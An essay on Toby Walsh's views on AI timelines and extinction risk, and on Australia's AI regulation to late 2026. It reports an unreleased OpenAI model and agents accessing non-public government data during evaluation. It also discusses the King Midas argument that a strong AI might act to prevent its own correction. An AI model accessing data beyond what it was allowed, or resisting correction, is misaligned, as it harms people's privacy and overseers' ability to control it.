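Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked two groups of experts and one group of non-experts when machines would reach human level. The experts were authors at two leading AI conferences, and robotics researchers from a conference and a professional society. The non-experts were readers of a news article on The Conversation about a poker-playing program. Most of the questionnaire was about jobs, and the non-experts thought more occupations were at risk of automation than the experts did. The final question asked by what dates there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

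| Group | Responses | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 90% chance (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The experts' 90% dates are imprecise because the only options beyond 2100 were "after 2100" and "never". Their 50% dates are more reliable, and the title of Walsh's book *2062* (2018) fits them. The match is slightly inexact, since the survey was about machines matching a typical human and the book is about machines exceeding human intelligence.

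Walsh ran the survey because he suspected that enthusiasm had skewed an earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The median date for a 50% chance in that poll was 2040, but 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. The experts in Walsh's survey put the date more than two decades later, and he concluded that the public's expectations might need dampening.

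He has since moved most of the way towards the earlier forecasts. In Big Issue's *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, an essay probably from the winter of 2025–26, he wrote that he might now change the title of *2062* to "2042". That is two years after the enthusiasts' date and three years after the one given by readers of The Conversation. Some people in the field suggest even earlier dates. Reed (2026) summarised a June interview in which Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

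### The 2025 essay: "I'm not worried"

Walsh's best-known statement on extinction is his February 2025 essay *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity* (Walsh, 2025), whose headline describes him as a professor of AI who is "not worried". He nevertheless conceded that machines that match us will probably go on to surpass us. He also wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, "has a point" when he says that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones, and noted that apes now depend on human goodwill.

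Walsh's reassurance starts from the ways a machine might kill everyone, such as attacking power grids, designing a lethal pathogen, or releasing the toxic nanomachines that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has imagined. All of these require agency, the ability to act in the world. Walsh argued that giving AI agency over critical infrastructure or DNA synthesis would be very irresponsible, and that society already has safeguards to keep human attackers away from both.

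This premise is conditional, and he knew that companies were already building agents, which he called "especially troubling". By September 2026, agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), although the article also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The safeguards are also a weak point, because people designed them to stop human attackers, and a superintelligence would by definition be much more capable.

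"Putting agency aside", Walsh gave three further reasons for calm. He thinks intelligence brings wisdom and humility, since the smartest person knows how little they know. That may often be true of people, but a machine that understands human values will not necessarily care about them. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky argues that current training methods, which reward a system when people approve of its answers, do not produce a mind that wants good things in new situations.

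Walsh also argued that organisations are already a form of superintelligence. No one can build a nuclear power station alone, but a company can, and companies have not caused human extinction. The comparison is flawed because a company consists of people, while a superintelligent machine might not need them. A company's staff have to eat and breathe, and they sometimes refuse orders, so the company can't easily outlive humanity and its staff are unlikely to want it to.

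His remaining reason is that competition keeps intelligence in check, as Apple checks Samsung, provided that governments regulate the market. His own example of the apes counts against this, because humans have always competed fiercely with one another and this has helped apes very little. Competition between AI systems might stop any one of them from dominating without giving people much say. Competition between AI companies also gives them a reason to cut corners, and Walsh called the incentives to win the AI race "worrying".

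He concluded that the risks of AI are not new and that institutions can adapt to them as they did to earlier technologies. Later in 2025 he argued that people overrate intelligence. "It's not intelligence that we need to worry about, it's power," he said in SBS's *Death by Robot*, adding that humanity's real superpower is its society. This is a good answer to stories in which a program takes over the world by thought alone. But intelligence is one way of getting power, and machines that can copy themselves and work together could also have something like a society.

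### *God AI* and the King Midas problem

Walsh's book *God AI* came out in Australia in September 2026 and in the United States on 1 December. The bookseller Harry Hartog's listing shows eight chapters, including ones on the singularity, "X-Risk" and "AI Extinction". On 5 December Live Science published an excerpt, Walsh and Osborne (2026), *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, about how a badly thought-out instruction to an advanced AI could end in disaster.

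Stuart Russell, Walsh's partner in the 2015 weapons letter, made King Midas a central image of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat. Similarly, an AI system told to minimise deaths on a hospital's wards could improve care, or it could discharge patients just before they die. If the system is weak, the staff notice and change the instruction. A much stronger system might, without any malice, foresee the change and try to prevent it, because a new instruction would stop it from carrying out the old one. Russell's remedy, as expanding.mind's *Human Compatible* summarises it, is to build machines that are unsure what people want and so have a reason to ask permission and accept correction.

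The King Midas problem is hard to reconcile with the 2025 essay. The worry is that a superintelligent machine would understand that the hospital wanted its patients alive but would discharge them anyway. If intelligence reliably brought wisdom, the machine would act on that understanding. Walsh had already accepted that AI needs aligning with human values when he spoke at the 2025 Sydney Writers' Festival. UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity* reports that the novelist Jeanette Winterson pointed to Gaza and Ukraine there and asked which values he meant.

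Bill Browne, who reviewed the book in The Point, wrote that Walsh explains why people are "rightly concerned" about extinction and expects smarter-than-human AI, probably within this lifetime. Browne found the long chapter on existential risk the weakest because it covers remote threats such as cobalt bombs and neglects war, famine and disease. This is a little unfair, since the chapter is about extinction and few wars or famines could kill everyone. Walsh also links the fear of extinction to a cluster of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, whose followers he describes as "white male geeks". Browne objected, more convincingly, that he could not see why their fears should be wrong if Walsh's are credible.

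### Did his estimate change?

Walsh's timetable and emphasis have certainly changed, but there is much less evidence that he now thinks extinction is more likely. When SBS asked how worried he was, he took it as a question about his "p(doom)", the probability he assigns to an AI catastrophe, but he gave no number. He described himself as "somewhat more cautious than Geoff Hinton" about calling AI an existential risk. That suggests a figure below Hinton's 10% to 20%, but it could be 5% or 0.05%.

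In February 2026 he gave a speech at the National Press Club in Canberra called "AI: doom or boom?". "In hindsight, the title should not be boom or doom, but boom AND doom," he said, according to Blair (2026), in *Top AI Expert Warns Australia Is Unprepared for Future Challenges*. But he mostly discussed present dangers, such as scams and chatbots, so the speech is weak evidence of his view on extinction. In *God AI* he repeats the argument that corporations are already superintelligent and, according to Browne, still accuses AI's boosters of overrating intelligence and neglecting power. NetGalley's *God AI* (2026) carries the American publisher's description of extinction as a "very real possibility", but the publisher wrote that to sell the book.

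Most likely, Walsh has always thought extinction possible, still thinks it less likely than Hinton does, and now considers it near enough to write a book about. If so, "not worried" was a poor summary of his view even in 2025. He may instead have raised his estimate without saying so, since bringing the date forward by 20 years leaves much less time for the institutions he relies on to adapt.

In his essays, Walsh does not discuss three public statements on which he might have been expected to take a side, and readers should not assume that he either signed or refused to sign them. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and over 33,000 people signed, according to Skeptic. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by Hinton, that put the risk of extinction from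 AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The October 2025 statement would be the hardest to reconcile with Walsh's essays, because in both he welcomes the arrival of machines smarter than us.

### Between the doomers and the sceptics

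Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most extreme position, stated in the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their best reply to Walsh is that he offers reasons for hope but no method. Yudkowsky said in his TED talk that there is "nothing resembling a real engineering plan" for surviving superintelligence, and Walsh's appeals to wisdom, competition and good institutions don't provide one. Walsh's best reply is that being clever is not the same as being able to take over. Lawfare's review calls the book's central thesis unproven because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system.

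Hinton and Russell don't claim that extinction is certain, and their case for concern doesn't depend on it. Hinton describes his estimate of 10% to 20% as a gut feeling, as BJGP Life's *If anyone builds it everyone dies* notes, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But even a small risk to everyone is a very large expected loss. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who had long worried more about climate change than about AI, explained in October 2026 why he had nonetheless agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculated that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, someone who thinks Hinton's estimate is ten times too high still has good reason to worry.

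The linguist Emily Bender calls talk of doom a distraction from actual harms, including discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation, according to *Existential risk I don't get it*. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball goes further and calls the extinction story one that the AI industry itself has imposed. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Their best point is that regulators have limited time, and companies may prefer them to spend it on hypothetical machines. But that point concerns motives and priorities, and it doesn't address the King Midas problem. It also fits some of the worriers badly, since Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks.

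Australian researchers are divided in much the same way. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), Aaron Snoswell told The Conversation that all AI risks ultimately come from human choices, which is close to Walsh's view that the people behind the machines are the danger. Niusha Shafiabady answered yes, citing how quickly the leading models are gaining general abilities.

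In 2025 Walsh was somewhere between Hinton and the sceptics, and with *God AI* he has moved closer to Hinton and Russell. He shares Bender's concern about present harms but, by Browne's account, does not let it distract him from the existential threat. He still has no detailed answer to Yudkowsky about how to make a superintelligence safe. His reassurance in 2025 depended on governments passing effective laws to restrict what AI can do.

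## The case for AI laws in Australia, 2023 to 2026

Walsh proposed an AI law in 2015, long before Australian politicians took up the subject. In his essay *Turing's Red Flag*, he suggested that designers should build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and that these systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The title refers to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to judge machines by whether they could pass as human in conversation, and to a British law of 1865 that required someone with a flag to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road.

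In 2018, for example, Google demonstrated an assistant that phoned a hair salon and booked an appointment, saying "um" and not disclosing that it was software. After criticism, Google promised that the assistant would identify itself. California and the European Union have since passed narrower versions of Walsh's rule. The rule is cheap to follow and easy to understand, but criminals will ignore it, and it doesn't protect someone who knows that a chatbot is a machine and trusts it anyway.

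Two of Walsh's books make a broader case for regulation. In *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022) he discusses biased algorithms, facial recognition and crashes by self-driving cars, and argues that machines are not moral agents, so the people who build and use them must be held responsible for what the machines do. In *Faking It* (2023) he argues that AI imitates human intelligence without real understanding, and that this makes it good at deceiving people. The claim about understanding looks weaker now that models match or beat skilled people at much coding work, but the case for regulation depends only on the claim about deception.

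### Guardrails proposed and abandoned

The Australian government began consulting on "safe and responsible AI" in June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, and more than 500 people and organisations sent submissions. In its interim response in January 2024, the government conceded that existing laws did not do enough to prevent AI from causing harm. The next month Ed Husic, the industry minister, appointed a temporary AI expert group to advise on binding rules for high-risk uses. Its 12 members included Walsh and Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney.

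Husic published ten proposed guardrails in September 2024. Under them, the developer of software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have had to test it, keep records and check the quality of its data. The employer would have had to make sure that a person could intervene, and to give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. Another guardrail would have made companies tell people when they were dealing with AI, much as Walsh had proposed in 2015. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment. The government had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws one by one or pass a single AI Act.

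Tim Ayres replaced Husic after the May 2025 election, and in August the government quietly dropped its plan for a permanent AI advisory board. By then it had spent $188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. In December the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails.

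A week earlier, the government had announced an AI Safety Institute costing about $30 million. Ayres and Charlton said in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that it would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and advise where legislation might need updating. Existing regulators remain responsible for enforcement. Walsh welcomed the institute, but it sits inside the industry department, so it is no substitute for the independent board the government had dropped.

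### The argument for existing law

The government argues that most Australian law is technology-neutral, so a ban on misleading customers applies whether a salesperson or a chatbot misleads them. *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, cites a Treasury review which found that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as buyers of anything else. It adds that regulators already know their sectors, and that the government can pass targeted laws where it finds gaps, as it did when it criminalised non-consensual deepfake pornography.

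In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to Australia's output over a decade, and warned that badly designed rules could put some of this at risk. It wanted the government to review existing laws for gaps first, pause the mandatory guardrails in the meantime, and treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. This order makes sense if the review is quick and regulators act on it.

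Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety isn’t much more than a single dot point*, doubt that this will happen. It is often hard to work out why an AI system did something, which makes it hard to establish who is liable. They also point out that Australian courts have had almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. The government therefore has very little experience of applying existing law to AI to support its confidence in that law.

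They also cite a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost 50 years ago. Rules are easy to change while a technology is new, but nobody yet knows which rules it needs. By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. The Productivity Commission worries more about regulating too early, and Walsh about regulating too late. His main example is social media, which governments left largely unregulated until it was part of most teenagers' lives.

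### The Press Club address

Walsh replied to the government on 25 February 2026 at the National Press Club in Canberra. He asked what made Australia "so special" that it could enjoy the benefits of AI without the new laws that other nations were introducing. He said the government had ignored almost all of his advice, and that members of the temporary AI expert group would now give advice in public.

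The comparison with other nations is only partly fair. The European Union, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan had passed AI laws, but Bello y Villarino and Fraser note that the United States and Britain had no comprehensive ones. Walsh also argued that new harms need new laws, citing the ban on distributing deepfake nudes. The ban shows that existing laws can leave gaps, but the government accepts this and favours targeted fixes of this kind. The example doesn't show that Australia needs a general AI Act.

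His strongest material was about chatbots. He spoke about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American whose parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and helped him plan his death. Walsh said OpenAI's own documents showed that it had removed safeguards to encourage engagement. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death. Walsh also said that Australians, or their relatives, were writing to him about chatbots that had confirmed wild theories, and he blamed companies for designing chatbots to agree with their users. A Turing Red Flag would not help these users, because they already know they are talking to a machine. Protecting them would require rules on how companies design and test chatbots.

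Walsh said that Meta made 10% of its 2024 revenue, more than US$16 billion, from advertisements for scams and banned goods. In UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026), he compares the company to an electronics retailer, which people would expect the authorities to close by the weekend if a tenth of the goods on its shelves were counterfeit or illegal. He also condemned software that makes fake nude images, and deepfakes that make it harder to tell truth from falsehood.

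His other main complaint was about copyright. AI companies had trained their models on books, music and journalism, including his own books, without consent or payment, and he called this theft. Ikonomou reports in *Call to protect Australia's cultural heritage from AI* that he warned Australia could lose its authors, film-makers and musicians because they could no longer make a living from their work. He thought new intellectual property laws might be necessary.

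### His figures

Walsh said that 1.2 million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This matches what OpenAI published in October 2025, which was 0.15% of about 800 million weekly users. But the figure counts users in distress, and doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped.

The Meta figure is less solid. It was a projection of the year's revenue, taken from internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, and Meta called it rough and overly inclusive. Even half that amount would be a lot of money from fraud and banned goods, so his argument still holds, but he should have called the figure an estimate.

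He also said that Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia over the past five years. That is plausible, since Canada's 2024 budget alone promised C$2.4 billion, between five and six times the existing Australian commitments of just over $460 million counted in the National AI Plan. He put Singapore's investment at fifteen times Australia's. If he meant total spending, Singapore invested more than sixty times as much per person, because it has less than a quarter of Australia's population. A ratio that large probably depends heavily on what he counted as AI investment.

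Finally, he said that Australia spends 1.68% of GDP on all research and development, which is close to official estimates, and should double that to match other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Doubling it would give 3.36%, which is well above the OECD average of about 2.7% and nearer to Sweden's level. Ikonomou reports that Sweden was one of the countries he had in mind.

### More money and tighter rules

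Walsh wanted Australia to spend much more on AI and to regulate it more strictly. The two are compatible in principle, because he wanted public money for local research, computing and talent, while his complaints were mostly about large American companies. Good rules could also increase the use of AI by making people trust it more. In a survey in August 2026, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

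Walsh's demands for regulation and investment conflict more in practice than in principle. A general AI law would also bind Australian start-ups, which have fewer lawyers than Google to help them comply. Copyright is the hardest case, because a local company that wants to train a model on Australian books would have to pay for them, while a foreign rival may already have trained on them without paying. Walsh could answer that the rival should pay too, but Australia would struggle to enforce that against training done overseas. Public funding could cover some of the local company's costs, but the stricter copyright rules Walsh wants would then make the investment he wants more expensive.

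### The government changes course

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a different approach in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He promised national standards for AI, with legislation in early 2027, and a new Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, gives most detail on data centres, whose owners would have to underwrite new power supplies and use water efficiently. It also promises that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The government had already ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let companies copy copyrighted works for training without permission.

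Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* quotes Weatherall, Walsh's former colleague on the temporary AI expert group, as saying voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot". Sue Keay, the UNSW AI Institute's director, welcomed the announcement but found it "very light on detail" about public investment in building AI in Australia. Walsh made a similar point to SBS, saying Australia could learn from Britain, which had also offered additional funding.

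The government followed the speech with a list of consumer safety priorities. According to the Attorney-General's Department, these include a digital duty of care, meaning a legal obligation on companies to build safety into their products and deal with potential harms in advance. This duty is the closest the government has come to the rule on chatbot design needed to address Walsh's examples. In August, parliament set up the joint select committee on AI, with members from both main parties.

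### OpenAI's apology and the inquiry

The inquiry soon had an Australian incident to examine. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation had accessed non-public statistics in a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Albanese disclosed the breach later that month. OpenAI said its model had not accessed personal health records.

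Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee in Sydney on 6 October, "I want to begin with an apology" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. He and Anthropic's representative both said their companies would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents.

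In *The Guardian* the next day, Walsh wrote that it was "disappointing" that committee members had not put a few harder questions to Kwon. Brookes reported that when he appeared before the committee on 21 October, Senator Jonathon Duniam, the Liberal deputy chair, demanded to know why Walsh had not sent members those questions beforehand. Duniam's complaint was partly reasonable, since Walsh had offered to keep advising politicians whether they wanted it or not. But members of parliament are responsible for their own questions and have staff to help them prepare.

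The record of the hearing contains evidence for both men's views. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", and the hearing produced a useful admission that it might have gone undiscovered. But Andrew Hastie, an opposition member, invited Kwon to spend 60 seconds selling the benefits of AI to Australian parents and workers. Darcie Newland, a policy officer at the Working with Women Alliance, made a different criticism in The Point, writing that the committee had not asked about harms already under way, such as fake sexual images and discrimination. Walsh had covered some of the same harms in February.

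The committee had sent Albanese its early advice in a letter on 12 October, nine days before Walsh appeared, so his evidence that day cannot have influenced it. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that members wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety. They also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Critics accused the government of vetting the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

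### What became policy

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safety and security standards for companies that develop the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, and a regulator to enforce them. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and use, and report incidents quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

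The committee's final report followed later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* says they include payment for creators whose work trains AI models, penalties for companies that don't comply, and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. Members also backed data centres and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. None of these recommendations is law yet.

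The government has therefore accepted Walsh's argument that Australia needs new AI laws, but parliament has not passed the ones the government promised. The frontier standards are also narrower than the 2024 guardrails. They target a handful of powerful developers and would do little about scam advertisements or an employer's biased hiring software. The digital duty of care would reach further because, as Newland notes, the proposal expressly covers chatbots. The government has also adopted Walsh's principle on copyright, but has not settled how creators will get paid.

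He has had less success with his other demands. The government has not revived the permanent advisory board or committed to anything like doubling research spending. When it dropped the guardrails, it also dropped a general duty for machines to identify themselves as machines, leaving voluntary guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

It is hard to say how much of the change is due to Walsh. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the November measures as the government's response to the OpenAI breach, and the breach is very likely the main reason for their timing and focus on security. But Albanese had promised legislation in July, two months before the government knew about the breach. Walsh's speech may have contributed to that decision, along with years of pressure from other academics, artists and advocacy groups.
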